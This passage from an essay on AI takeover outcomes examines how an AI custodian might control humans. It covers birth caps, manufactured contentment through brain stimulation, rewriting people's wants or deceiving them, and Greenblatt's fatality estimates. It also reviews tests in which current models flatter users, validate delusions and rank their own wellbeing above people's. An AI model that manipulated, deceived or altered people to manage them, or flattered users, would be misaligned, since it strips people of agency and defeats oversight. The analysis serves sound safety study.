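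China allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but births did not recover for long. In 2025 the country had 5.6 births per 1,000 people, its lowest rate on record, and its population shrank by 3.4 million, according to Wood Mackenzie. A limit that lasts for decades may therefore matter less over time as people come to want small families. Its effect on births may also be hard to reverse, since Qazinform notes that cash benefits, parental leave and housing support generally raise births only modestly.

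An AI that needed more human births might try to force them, as Romania did when it banned most abortions in 1966. Fertility nearly doubled within a year, from 1.9 births per woman to 3.7, but soon began to fall again as people found ways around the ban. An AI that watched everyone could block those workarounds, which would leave women with even less choice than they had in Romania.

### A cap with free choice beneath it

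A custodian could cap the total population and let people decide for themselves how to stay below it. This would interfere much less than giving every woman the same limit. Suppose a third of women want no children, a third want two and a third want four. The average is two, just below the replacement rate. Under a cap on the total, all of them could have the families they wanted, while a two-child limit would prevent a third of them from doing so and reduce the average to 1.33.

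If people wanted more children than the cap allowed, they would need a way to allocate births. The economist Kenneth Boulding suggested in 1964 that governments could issue licences to have children and let people trade them. People who wanted large families could then buy licences from those who wanted no children, but the rich could have larger families than the poor. A lottery would avoid this, but some people might never have a child. The least harmful rule would probably guarantee everyone a first child and allocate only the remaining births.

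With such a guarantee, a cap seems compatible with flourishing. People could still decide whether to have children, when and with whom, and raise them as they liked. Someone who wanted six children might be disappointed, but people already give up projects because others need the same land or water. The cap would do more damage if the custodian chose the parents or inspected women's bodies to find unauthorised pregnancies, because people would then lose their privacy too.

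It would also matter whether the custodian could justify the number. If people had the whole Solar System to live in, a cap of 20 billion would be hard to defend as a physical necessity. If groups with large families grew until they filled the available places, everyone else might want a rule restricting those groups in particular. People could argue about that rule in their own councils, but Sparrow would presumably say they were still unfree if the custodian could overrule them.

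Very long lives would make any fixed population cap much harder to live with. A constant population of 8.2 billion has room for about 100 million births a year if people live for 80 years, but only about eight million if they live for 1,000. If lifespans increased suddenly when the population was already at the cap, hardly anyone would die for centuries, so hardly anyone could have a child. If nobody ever died, there could be no more births, which is the childless future that Soares described.

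A custodian could avoid this by raising the cap as people settled more of space. If they spread outwards at a constant speed through evenly scattered stars, the number of stars reached would grow with the cube of the time since they set out. After *t* years, the population could then grow by about 3 ÷ *t* a year, which is 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000. At 0.03%, a couple who never died could have a child about once every 1,700 years.

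## Manufactured contentment in place of a good life

*Manufactured contentment* is satisfaction that a custodian produces by altering people's minds or deceiving them rather than by improving their lives. A custodian that refused to let a couple have a child, for example, would leave them unhappy unless it also removed their wish for one. Manufactured contentment is most likely if the AI cares about some measure of people's welfare, such as mood, approval or the absence of complaints, rather than about the people themselves.

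Suppose an AI custodian scores people by the share of their wishes that come true. A man with ten wishes, six of which have come true, scores 60%. The AI could raise his score to 100% either by granting the other four or by making him stop wanting them. If those four were a private workshop, a journey abroad, a say in local government and a third child, removing the wishes would also spare the AI some risk and some arguments. An AI that cared only about the score would have no reason to grant the wishes rather than remove them.

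In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that edits humans to suit its own tastes. An AI might instead edit people to be satisfied with whatever it gave them, and what it did would depend on what it measured. If it counted complaints, it could eliminate them by making people unable to speak, which wouldn't even make them content. If it wanted approval, it would have to influence what people thought of it, though users of today's chatbots already approve of some conversations that weaken their control over their own lives.

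### Four ways to stop a complaint

A woman in a closed settlement might complain every week that she can't visit the sea. The custodian could open the road, or it could stop her complaints in at least four other ways.

The custodian could stimulate her brain so that she felt intense pleasure whatever she did. If the pleasure never let up, she would probably stop gardening, seeing friends and thinking about the sea, and the custodian would have to feed her. Even if the custodian then unlocked every door, she would still have lost most of her life because she would have no reason to do anything. Brief doses would do less harm, but she might complain between them.

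It could raise her normal mood, so that she was cheerful on most days but still felt better after good news than after bad. She would still want to see the sea and could still campaign for a road, so all five goods could survive and the complaints might continue. But she and her neighbours might mind the closed road less, which would put less pressure on the custodian to open it.

An AI custodian that had closed a woman's road to the sea could remove her interest in going there. She could keep her friends and her privacy, and the AI could even open the road, because she wouldn't use it. If it also removed her wish for children or for difficult work, it would have made choices that should be hers.

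Or the AI could take her to a false sea. This would leave her mind alone, so she would still object if she found out. Her friendships would be real if her friends were living under the same illusion, but not if the AI was playing their parts. If she spent ten years counting the seabirds, she would have learned nothing about any actual bird. The AI would have to watch her constantly to know what to show her next.

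| Method | Community | Movement | Meaningful activity | Reproduction | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant intense pleasure | Lost | Possible but unused | Lost | Possible but unused | Lost if the AI monitors the brain |
| Raised mood | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Changed wants | Kept if people still want company | Possible, but the AI chooses where people want to go | The AI chooses the projects | The AI chooses who wants children | Can be kept |
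| Deception | Kept if the other people are real | Mostly illusory | Kept only where results are real | Can be kept | Lost |

The row for raised mood assumes that the custodian changes nothing else. Any of these methods would also make the other goods easier to take away, because people would object less.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

Writers usually take the technology for granted in stories about enforced happiness, but the evidence that anyone could produce such happiness is thin. Much of that evidence goes back to a mistake by the psychologist James Olds, who was new to brain surgery and put an electrode much too far forward in his first rat (Norgren, 2015, *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*). When he switched on the current while the rat was in one corner of a table, it kept returning to that corner. He and Peter Milner then let rats press a bar to stimulate themselves,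 and described the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

In a later review, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) described how strong the effect could be. One rat stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, enduring far more painful shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would endure to eat. But the effect depended on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed about 1,000 times whether it had access for one hour a day or all day, as if that were enough.

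Psychologists then assumed that whatever an animal worked for must give it pleasure. Neuroscientists now distinguish *wanting* something from *liking* it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the brain's circuits for liking as small and fragile, and those for wanting as robust. Researchers judge how much a rat likes a taste from the faces it makes. In a 1991 experiment, Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated a part of the brain that rats will work hard to have stimulated. The rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but their faces showed no more liking for sweet tastes.

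Other interventions do seem to increase liking. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) lists several small brain areas where drugs or other manipulations make rats react more positively to sugar. These results concern brief reactions to a taste, not contentment with a life. A custodian that judged its success by how eagerly people sought stimulation could fill the world with people who craved it but hardly enjoyed it.

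### Robert Heath's patients

Experiments on people should have settled whether electrical brain stimulation gives pleasure, because people can describe how it feels. In 1950, doctors led by the psychiatrist Robert Heath began a programme of brain stimulation at Tulane University in New Orleans. It lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients (Baumeister, 2000, *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*). The doctors first tried to treat schizophrenia, and later many other conditions.

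In an experiment his group published in 1963, a 35-year-old man had electrodes in eight parts of his brain. He could stimulate himself with a lever and a button, but the researchers kept changing which electrodes these controlled. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* treats the experiment as a clear example of mind control.

Heath's best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with depression. He pressed his button about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. Heath reported that B-19 had "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)", but critics point out that he never quoted B-19 as saying it felt good. In the BBC's *The science of addiction*, Berridge said the stimulation made B-19 feel very sexually aroused, which needn't mean that he enjoyed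 it. The neuroscientist David Linden wrote in the Huffington Post that B-19 clearly found it intensely pleasurable.

*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a study of two patients, found that people will stimulate their own brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure, so a high rate doesn't prove that the stimulation feels good. Another patient's own description is better evidence that it can. When doctors stimulated part of her insula, a region deep in the brain, she reported "a very pleasant funny sensation of floating", according to The Psychologist, though this was a passing sensation during a medical procedure.

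Heath also tried to change what B-19 wanted, hoping to make him heterosexual. After leaving hospital, B-19 had a relationship with a woman for several months and had sex with men less often, though he didn't stop. Linden doubts that he ever became heterosexual, and no long-term follow-up was available. In a German trial of stimulation for depression, one patient noticed nothing when his electrode came on, but remarked that he had never visited Cologne Cathedral and planned to go, which he did the next day. The trip may have been a coincidence. If it wasn't, stimulation can give people a wish that feels like their own, and they would have no reason to complain about it.

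The BBC calls the experiment on B-19 "shabby and shameful". Baumeister found that public accounts of the Tulane programme were nearly all admiring for almost twenty years, until sharp criticism began in the early 1970s. Heath's biographer Lone Frank argues in History News Network's *Was a Tulane Psychiatrist Described by Some as a Monster a Victim of Presentism?* that people judge him unfairly by present standards. Even if she is right, Heath was treating a man's sexuality as an illness, and his results are still weak evidence because they rest largely on individual patients and the experimenters' own accounts of them.

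His cases also provide little evidence about lasting contentment. Scientific American reports that patients' symptoms returned when the stimulation stopped. Someone who wants to press a button again after three hours may be enjoying it, but may equally be unable to stop. A superhuman AI might find much better methods than a surgeon in the 1960s, but nobody has shown that brain stimulation could keep a person content for years.

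### A woman who feels little pain or fear

A Scottish hospital found better evidence by accident. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes a 66-year-old woman who needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She had often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her own flesh. Hot chillies gave her mouth a pleasant glow. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, and at 70 she had the lowest possible scores on anxiety and depression questionnaires.

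She has two genetic differences that affect FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which the body makes and which acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. She carries a common variant that weakens the enzyme and lacks a stretch of DNA in a nearby region that the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the average for four other people. Her son has the missing stretch but not the common variant, and he feels pain somewhat less than most people.

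Her case shows that someone with a very calm, cheerful temperament can live an ordinary life, but not that the mutation made her happy. She had a husband, two children and good health apart from arthritis, and many people without the mutation are happy too. No one tested whether she would have stayed cheerful in a locked shelter. The questionnaires covered only recent symptoms, so they can't measure contentment over a lifetime.

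Copying her condition in adults may also be difficult. Habib and colleagues note that recent trials of drugs that block FAAH were unsuccessful. One drug failed to relieve pain from knee arthritis, and another caused an acute neurological disorder. The woman was born with her mutation, so her brain developed with it.

### A better mood without a smaller life

People might be better off if a custodian could give them all the temperament of the woman in Scotland. She is talkative, active and close to her family, so her good mood evidently hasn't dulled her or ended her projects. People already differ in how cheerful they are by nature, and nobody thinks a cheerful person's friendships are less real.

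How the custodian raises people's moods matters. Suppose a quarrel with a friend lowers a man's mood by two points and making up raises it by two. If the custodian adds three points to his mood at all times, making up still raises it by two, so he has the same reason to do it. If the custodian holds his mood at a constant high level, making up doesn't make him feel any better. The philosopher David Pearce has long argued for the first kind of change, in which life still has better and worse moments but even the worse ones feel good.

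Pain and fear are also useful. Besides the burns, the woman had memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence. A custodian could perhaps prevent such side effects, or give people an alarm for hot stoves. Discontent also has a political use, because it leads people to demand changes, and that would be harder to replace. Townspeople who feel fine without a window may never demand one, and a custodian that listens only to complaints won't think to build it.

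Improving people's mood is therefore a good addition to the other goods but a poor substitute for them. If people had free movement, children and work they cared about, most would probably accept an improved mood as well, much as people take antidepressants to carry on with their lives. Using it to make confinement bearable would still be kinder than leaving people miserable, unless their misery would have persuaded the custodian to let them out.

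### Whether contentment would take the least effort

The argument for manufactured contentment depends on the assumption that altering people is easier than giving them a good life. But even a good life would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources, so an AI that cared about people at all would have little need to drug them to save energy.

An AI that kept humans in its custody could benefit from changing what they want, because this would avoid conflict with them. It might deny people freedom because freedom added a one-in-a-billion chance that they would build a rival AI. If removing their wish to build one cut that chance to one in ten billion, the AI might let them be free and watch them less. Many people might accept this change, since few have ever wanted to build a superintelligence. But the AI might also remove curiosity about computers, resentment of authority and the habit of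 keeping secrets, because any of these could lead someone to build a rival.

Changing what people want may do the most for the custodian's security. Raising their mood may do the least, even though it best preserves a good life, because someone who never panics is harder to deter and a cheerful engineer can still build a rival AI.

Even if a method of making people content rarely failed, it would leave some danger for the AI. If it failed for one person in a million, about 8,200 people in today's population would keep their old wishes. They might have few allies among their contented neighbours, but the AI would still have to find them.

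Some AIs that spared humans would have reasons not to alter them. An AI that wanted to know how humans live would spoil its evidence by altering them, because studying people whose wishes it had chosen would mostly teach it about its own choices. It could still alter one group for comparison and leave the others alone. An AI that kept humans as a backup for civilisation would need people who could worry about the future and act without the AI.

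An AI custodian that respected people's preferences would need their consent to manufacture their contentment, and might not get it. The usual test is the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its users any experiences they like. The common finding is the title of a LessWrong post, *Most people say they wouldn't choose the pleasure machine*. One commenter there argued that people can want something by mistake but can't like something by mistake, so liking is what has value. On that view, people who refuse the machine may be wrong about what would be good for them. But they may care about things other than how they feel, such as whether their friends are real.

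People may refuse to enter the experience machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that their present life was the machine's illusion, and roughly half chose to stay in it. This result would be a poor reason for a custodian AI to hide such a deception, since the half who wanted to leave would never get the chance. If the AI had changed what people wanted, asking them afterwards whether they approved would be useless, because it could have made them approve.

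An AI that wanted only to maximize contentment would find it easier to replace humans with simple, contented minds running on computers than to alter humans to make them content. It would keep humans alive only if it cared about the contentment of existing humans in particular.

### When an altered person counts as dead

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people. The estimate depends on which drastic alterations of a person he counts as death. He counts a change as death if it happens without the person's informed consent and either they would consider it at least as bad as death, or it makes them an extremely different person, with such different preferences that they behave very differently. He thinks such changes are unlikely, and allows that some outcomes could be worse than death without being death.

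The first condition makes sense only if it refers to what the person would have thought before the change. Otherwise, an AI that made its victims grateful would not count as having killed them. Some people will find the second condition too strict, since a man whose personality changes after a brain injury is still alive, and his family usually still treats him as the same man. But if an AI replaced everything a man cared about with new aims, it is hard to say what would be left of him except his memories and his body.

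Greenblatt gives no separate figure for alteration. He groups it with cases where AIs actively want people dead, and estimates that together these motives add about 8 percentage points to the chance that many people die and 4 points to the chance of extinction. The figures are low partly because he expects an AI that thought carefully about its aims to want something less specific than a particular state for the humans now alive. If every case in this group were alteration and altered people counted as survivors, the chance of extinction would fall from about 25% to 21%, and average deaths from about 50% to no lower than about 42%.

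The change could be much larger in the other direction. An AI might want to keep people alive and alter them only to make them easier to manage, and Greenblatt's 8 points may not include many such cases. If a quarter of the people he expects to survive were drastically altered without consent, his definition would count them as dead, and average deaths would rise from 50% to 62.5% without any more people biologically dying.

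Under his definition, constant intense pleasure would usually count as death, because people would abandon nearly everything they used to do. So would a thorough change in what they wanted, but not a modest rise in mood. Deception probably wouldn't count either, because a woman shown a false sea is still the same person, but it would if people would consider it as bad as death. Gradual change is harder to classify. The man who asks a hundred times for a slightly more agreeable companion agrees to every step, but he could give *informed* consent only if he knew where the steps would lead.

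Greenblatt's estimate of average deaths also covers only people alive now. A misaligned AI could leave all of them as they are and design their children to want only what it was willing to give them. Because the children would have been this way from the start, the AI would not have altered any existing person, and the death toll would be zero.

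## What tests of current AI systems show about their concern for people

Researchers can't test an AI custodian, but they can test the language models behind today's chatbots. If training has given these models any concern for people, it matters whether they care about people's choices, comfort or approval. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to quit her job and make kites. An assistant that respected her choices would help her plan the business. One that cared mainly about her comfort would urge her to keep her salary, and one that wanted her approval would tell her that the kites were bound to sell. With a custodian's powers, the assistant that cared about her comfort might keep her in a comfortable shelter, and the one that wanted her approval might find it easier to change what she approves of than to earn it.

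### Which lives a model would save

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models have consistent preferences at all. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They put most questions to each model ten times, and swapped the order of the options. They then gave each event an average value μ and a spread σ that best fitted the model's choices, so that the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is:

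P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two events have equal averages, the formula gives a 50% chance that the model prefers either one. If the gap between their averages equals their combined spread, it gives an 84% chance that the model prefers the one with the higher average. The formula predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, less than 1% of the time.

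Mazeika and colleagues compared how models value different lives by varying the number of people each option saved and fitting the curve *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *U* is utility and *N* is the number of people. The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and one atheist about ten Christians. They also implied that GPT-4o's own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's. An AI with such preferences could care about people in general but still leave some of them until last when moving everyone into shelters.

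The shape of the curve may matter as much as the ratios. On a logarithmic curve, going from one person to five million is worth about two-thirds as much as going from one to 8.2 billion. An AI that really valued people this way would gain fairly little from keeping billions rather than five million. Extending the curve that far is speculative because the choices were hypothetical and the model gave up nothing by making them.

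Larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, but also more opposed to having their own values changed. We can't infer much from either result about how the models value human freedom. Other experiments covered US policies and how models value delayed payments, but none focused on whether people should decide things for themselves.

### Whether these preferences are stable

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two options, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". This could mean that the models have no real preferences and just follow a habit. Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always giving the same letter. Their formula predicted other choices much better when they averaged answers over both orders of the options, which counted such answers as ties. But averaging would also cancel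 out a meaningless habit, so the improvement doesn't show that the models were expressing indifference.

They also checked whether wording mattered by translating the questions into other languages, adding typos, renaming the options and placing the questions after long stretches of code. The rankings stayed much the same.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) thought these changes were too superficial. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, make similar choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of preferences stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A rate of ten lives to one would become about 25 to one, or four to one. Choices about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups were among the least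 stable. The computer code that Mazeika and colleagues added was unrelated to the choices, so their check doesn't address this criticism.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also reports serious limits to surveys of models' cultural values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) shows that models' judgements depend on how researchers ask for them, but adds that people are inconsistent too.

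AI models' decisions may be steadier than their descriptions of themselves. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the instructions changed models' scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3% on average, but their decisions in described situations by only 2.5%. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that advanced models have a fairly fixed core of values, but one that doesn't reflect the diversity of human values. This would be a problem in an AI that had charge of people, because it might apply one set of values to people who hold many.

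### Whether assistants leave decisions to people

Economists distinguish *stated* preferences, which people report, from *revealed* preferences, which their actions show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A model that says it values freedom may still take over a user's decisions.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, looked at how 25 AI models respond to requests. They define human agency as the capacity to willingly shape one's future through action. For each of six behaviours, they had an AI model write user messages and kept 500 of them. A second model, OpenAI's o3, started each answer at ten points and deducted points for any faults.

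| Behaviour | Test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Accept a user's unusual value | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | Point out a false claim nobody asked about | 40% |
| Deferring important decisions | Leave a major life choice to the user | 39% |
| Encouraging learning | Guide a student without giving the answer | 34% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Decline to become a partner or adviser | 33% |
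| Asking clarifying questions | Ask for missing information | 24% |

The first test is the most relevant to life under a custodian. The invented users cared about something odd, such as palindromes, and had to choose between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. Models scored well if they helped users act on the odd value instead of steering them towards the money. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but came last on this test, with 25%, while Meta's scored 56%. Many human wants might look as arbitrary to an alien mind as a love of palindromes looks to most people. A custodian that behaved like the low-scoring models might give a pilgrim excellent housing but keep discouraging her from visiting the shrine.

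Some of the other tests give a model a higher score for refusing a user's request. For example, a model scores higher if it declines when a lonely man asks it to be his girlfriend, because Sturgeon and colleagues think such relationships can make people dependent, though they accept that others will disagree. The scores therefore depend partly on a judgement about which of a person's wishes count, a question Christiano and Soares also disagreed about.

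The scoring seems reasonable. When 468 people rated 900 of the answers, o3 agreed with their average rating better than individual raters agreed with the other raters' average. But the tests were in English, and each covered a single exchange, so they couldn't measure how an assistant changes someone over months.

Support for people's agency also rose and fell between generations of models. Twelve older models almost never asked clarifying questions, while four of the newest at the time scored between 62% and 81% on asking them. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%. More capable models are therefore not reliably more respectful of people's choices. What an AI inherits from human conduct might depend on training decisions that its developers change from year to year.

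### Conversations that people approve of

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million real conversations from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when the paper came out. The team looked for cases where Claude might leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over actions that ought to express their own values. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are.

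Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed with users who thought relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote users' messages to lovers and family word for word. Some users sent these messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users had usually sought Claude's judgment by asking what to do or whether they were right, and they came back for more after it answered.

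Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received higher approval than average. Users who showed signs of regretting an action gave much lower ratings, but those who had apparently come to believe something false still gave higher ones. Low ratings therefore signaled a problem only when people noticed that something had gone wrong, which is a difficulty for any custodian that relies on people to object, even if it sincerely asks them to.

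It is less clear whether training rewards such answers. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering answers among those picked hardly changed, so the model neither encouraged nor discouraged them much. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, whereas user ratings alone might have increased the share.

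Disempowerment potential also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, because the mix of people who left ratings may have changed, or those people may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The classification is imperfect, and it's impossible to tell from a transcript whether a user who accepted a ready-made message would have written something similar.

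### Flattery

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses tests that cover three forms of *sycophancy*, researchers' term for flattery and undue agreement. A model may abandon a correct answer when the user objects, adopt the user's opinions on politics or philosophy, or protect the user's self-image in a personal dilemma. Protecting the user's self-image is probably the easiest of the three to mistake for kindness.

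Every model tested in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) was sycophantic. On average, each agreed with participants, flattered them, and gave more reasons for their view than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the upward trend has been too small to distinguish from chance.

The harm may be limited, since the researchers also built chatbots more sycophantic than any of the ordinary models, and even these did not polarise people's choices. This may not hold for personal conflicts. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which talking to sycophantic models made people less willing to repair a quarrel. They also cite two randomised trials of longer contact with AI. Neither found lasting benefits to wellbeing, which suggests that people can enjoy an assistant's company and follow its advice without becoming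 better off.

### What developers ask for

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, including choices Claude would not make. It also asks Claude to consider their long-term wellbeing, without flattering them or trying to keep them talking. Anthropic accepts that people may rely on Claude, provided they would approve of that reliance if they thought about it.

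That last condition resembles extrapolated volition, and would cover the man with the agreeable companion if he would have refused the first request had he seen where it led. A custodian that followed the constitution closely would probably supply much of what a good life needs. But Claude models had the lowest scores for accepting unusual values, and some validated users' delusions. Those tests took place before Anthropic published this version of the constitution, so they show that the developer's good intentions had not been enough until then, but not whether this version helped.

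Anthropic doesn't rely on Claude having good values. Its constitution for Claude asks the model to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, as insurance in case training has given it flawed values. People would no longer have that insurance after a takeover.

### What present behaviour says about later aims

Christiano expects training on human conduct to pass on some regard for people, and these results don't rule that out. Claude's severe failures were rare, and an assistant that flatters people or steers them towards money could still care about them slightly. Even slight, distorted concern might be enough for people to survive. The results are less encouraging about whether people would live well, because models often put comfort or approval ahead of people's own choices.

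Soares and Yudkowsky think that an AI's good behaviour now is weak evidence of what it would want later. The tests can't show what it would want, because a model may behave well out of concern for people or because good behaviour earned reward. Suppose a model that cared about people would pass a test 95% of the time, and one that didn't would pass 90% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should be only 51% confident that a model that passed cares about people. Sycophancy also fits their prediction that training produces something close to what developers wanted but not the same, since developers wanted helpful assistants and got ones that tell people what they like to hear.

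Gaining power could also change this behaviour. Today, users can close the chat, and developers can retrain the model or switch it off. An AI that flattered people only because they controlled how it was treated would have no reason to continue after a takeover, but one that had come to want approval for its own sake would keep seeking it and have far better ways to get it.

A more informative experiment would put a model in charge of people who could not rate it, retrain it or switch it off, and test whether it still asked what they wanted. Researchers could simulate the people, but a misaligned AI capable of taking over might recognise the simulation, and would then have good reason to treat them well.

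## How people treat the animals they keep

Nobody can yet put an AI in charge of people who can't rate it, retrain it or switch it off, but humans have held that kind of power over other animals for thousands of years. Farmers, scientists, pet owners and conservationists keep animals for different reasons. Their record shows how much a weaker creature's life depends on what its keeper wants from it, though we can't use it to predict what an AI would do.

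### The Five Domains model

Animal welfare scientists divide an animal's needs much as some philosophers separate subsistence from flourishing. In the widely used Five Domains model, an assessor looks at an animal's nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions, and from these infers the fifth domain, the animal's mental state.

*The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020), the latest version of the model, links the first three domains mainly with *survival-critical* feelings such as thirst, pain and breathlessness, which push an animal to do what keeps it alive and fade once it has done so. The fourth domain covers how an animal chooses to interact with its surroundings, other animals and people. These interactions produce *situation-related* feelings, including boredom, loneliness and frustration, but also interest, attachment and a sense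 of control. A stabled horse can get all the nutrients it needs from concentrated feed and still be frustrated, because horses want to graze for hours.

The first version of the Five Domains model, from 1994, dealt only with the harm that experiments do to animals. Since 1997, New Zealand has required ethics committees to use the model when they assess research. Later versions added good experiences, because an animal can be free of every identified problem and still have nothing to enjoy. Assessors grade harm from A to E and enjoyment from 0 to +++. Mellor and colleagues reject numerical scores and don't combine the grades into a total, because nobody knows how much companionship makes up for a given amount of pain.

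The model fits humans less well than animals in two ways. It counts an opportunity only if the animal uses it, but a woman who never leaves her village still loses something when a custodian closes the road. It also treats welfare as a matter of feelings, a view that *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model* identifies with hedonism in philosophy. On that view, a drug that made a hen enjoy her cage would improve her welfare.

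### Farmed animals

People slaughtered 83 billion land animals for meat in 2022, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) cites an estimate by the Sentience Institute, a research group, that about 74% of the world's land livestock live on factory farms, or some 23 billion animals at any one time. That estimate is very uncertain, partly because it relies on assumptions from another organisation that doesn't clearly document its methods. Including farmed fish raises the share to 94%, but nobody knows the number of farmed fish to within a factor of five.

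The American estimate uses better data and puts the share of farmed animals that are factory-farmed at 99%. It counts an animal as factory-farmed if the animal is confined for at least 45 days a year on a large enough farm, regardless of how much space it has there. About three-quarters of American cattle meet this definition, which can include steers that grazed for most of their lives.

Farmed animals get food, water, shelter and protection from predators as long as they are worth keeping. Most chickens on factory farms live less than two months. Dairy farmers usually take calves from their mothers soon after birth, which distresses both, as Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* notes. Nearly all breeding sows in the European Union spend time in cages, according to The Brussels Times' *End of Cage Age*.

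The EU banned bare cages for laying hens in 2012. The larger cages that replaced them must give each hen 750 square centimetres, of which 600 are usable, slightly less than a sheet of A4 paper. They must also contain a nest, litter and a perch. According to G4Food's *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini*, which also gives these figures, the hen's wild ancestor lays 10 to 15 eggs a year, while a commercial hen lays about 266. Commercial hens draw on their own bones for the calcium in the shells, so their bones break easily, and letting them out of cages would not change how they have been bred.

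Male chicks of egg-laying breeds show what happens to animals that don't serve the farmer's purpose. People in the egg business could easily feed them but have no reason to, because males don't lay eggs and they grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Hatcheries in the EU therefore kill about 330 million of them a year, usually on the day they hatch.

### Laboratory animals

Researchers keep animals to obtain evidence. Katy Taylor and Laura Rego Alvarez estimated that laboratories worldwide used about 192 million animals in 2015, though many countries publish no count. British laboratories reported 2.68 million procedures in 2023, mostly on mice, fish and rats. Nearly half of these procedures were the breeding of genetically altered animals.

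An EU directive sets the minimum floor area for a 22-gram mouse at 70 square centimetres, a little more than a playing card. It also requires company for sociable species and material to nest in or explore. But an experimenter can get permission to withhold any of these when a study requires it. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover rats and mice bred for research, although laboratories with federal funding must follow other rules.

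Laboratory animals often have cleaner water, steadier temperatures and better protection from infection than animals anywhere else, because illness spoils experimental results. Many eat the same pellets all their lives, which counts as a shortcoming under the Five Domains model of animal welfare even when the pellets contain every nutrient they need. Researchers choose the animals' companions and mates, and usually decide when the animals die.

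Research chimpanzees are an exception. The US National Institutes of Health ended its support for invasive experiments on them in 2015, leaving the government with several hundred animals that it no longer needed but did not kill. A law passed in 2000 had already set up a sanctuary system for retired chimpanzees, with the government paying most of the cost. Congress first capped total spending at $30 million, then lifted the cap in 2013 when the money was about to run out. Retired chimpanzees live in groups and have trees to climb, although the sanctuary prevents them from breeding.

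### Pets

People keep pets mainly for company, and many spend more on a sick dog than they could sell it for. Cats with owners no longer have to search for food, which some people who expect AI to leave humans unharmed cite as evidence that domestication need not be a disaster. But Mellor and colleagues list indoor cats among animals whose urge to hunt goes unsatisfied unless their owners provide a good substitute. They also mention dogs so attached to people that they suffer whenever they are left alone.

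Owners decide where a pet goes and which animals it meets. In the United States, they have most cats and dogs neutered, largely to prevent unwanted litters. These decisions aren't necessarily cruel, and some protect the animal, but even affectionate owners make them for their pets.

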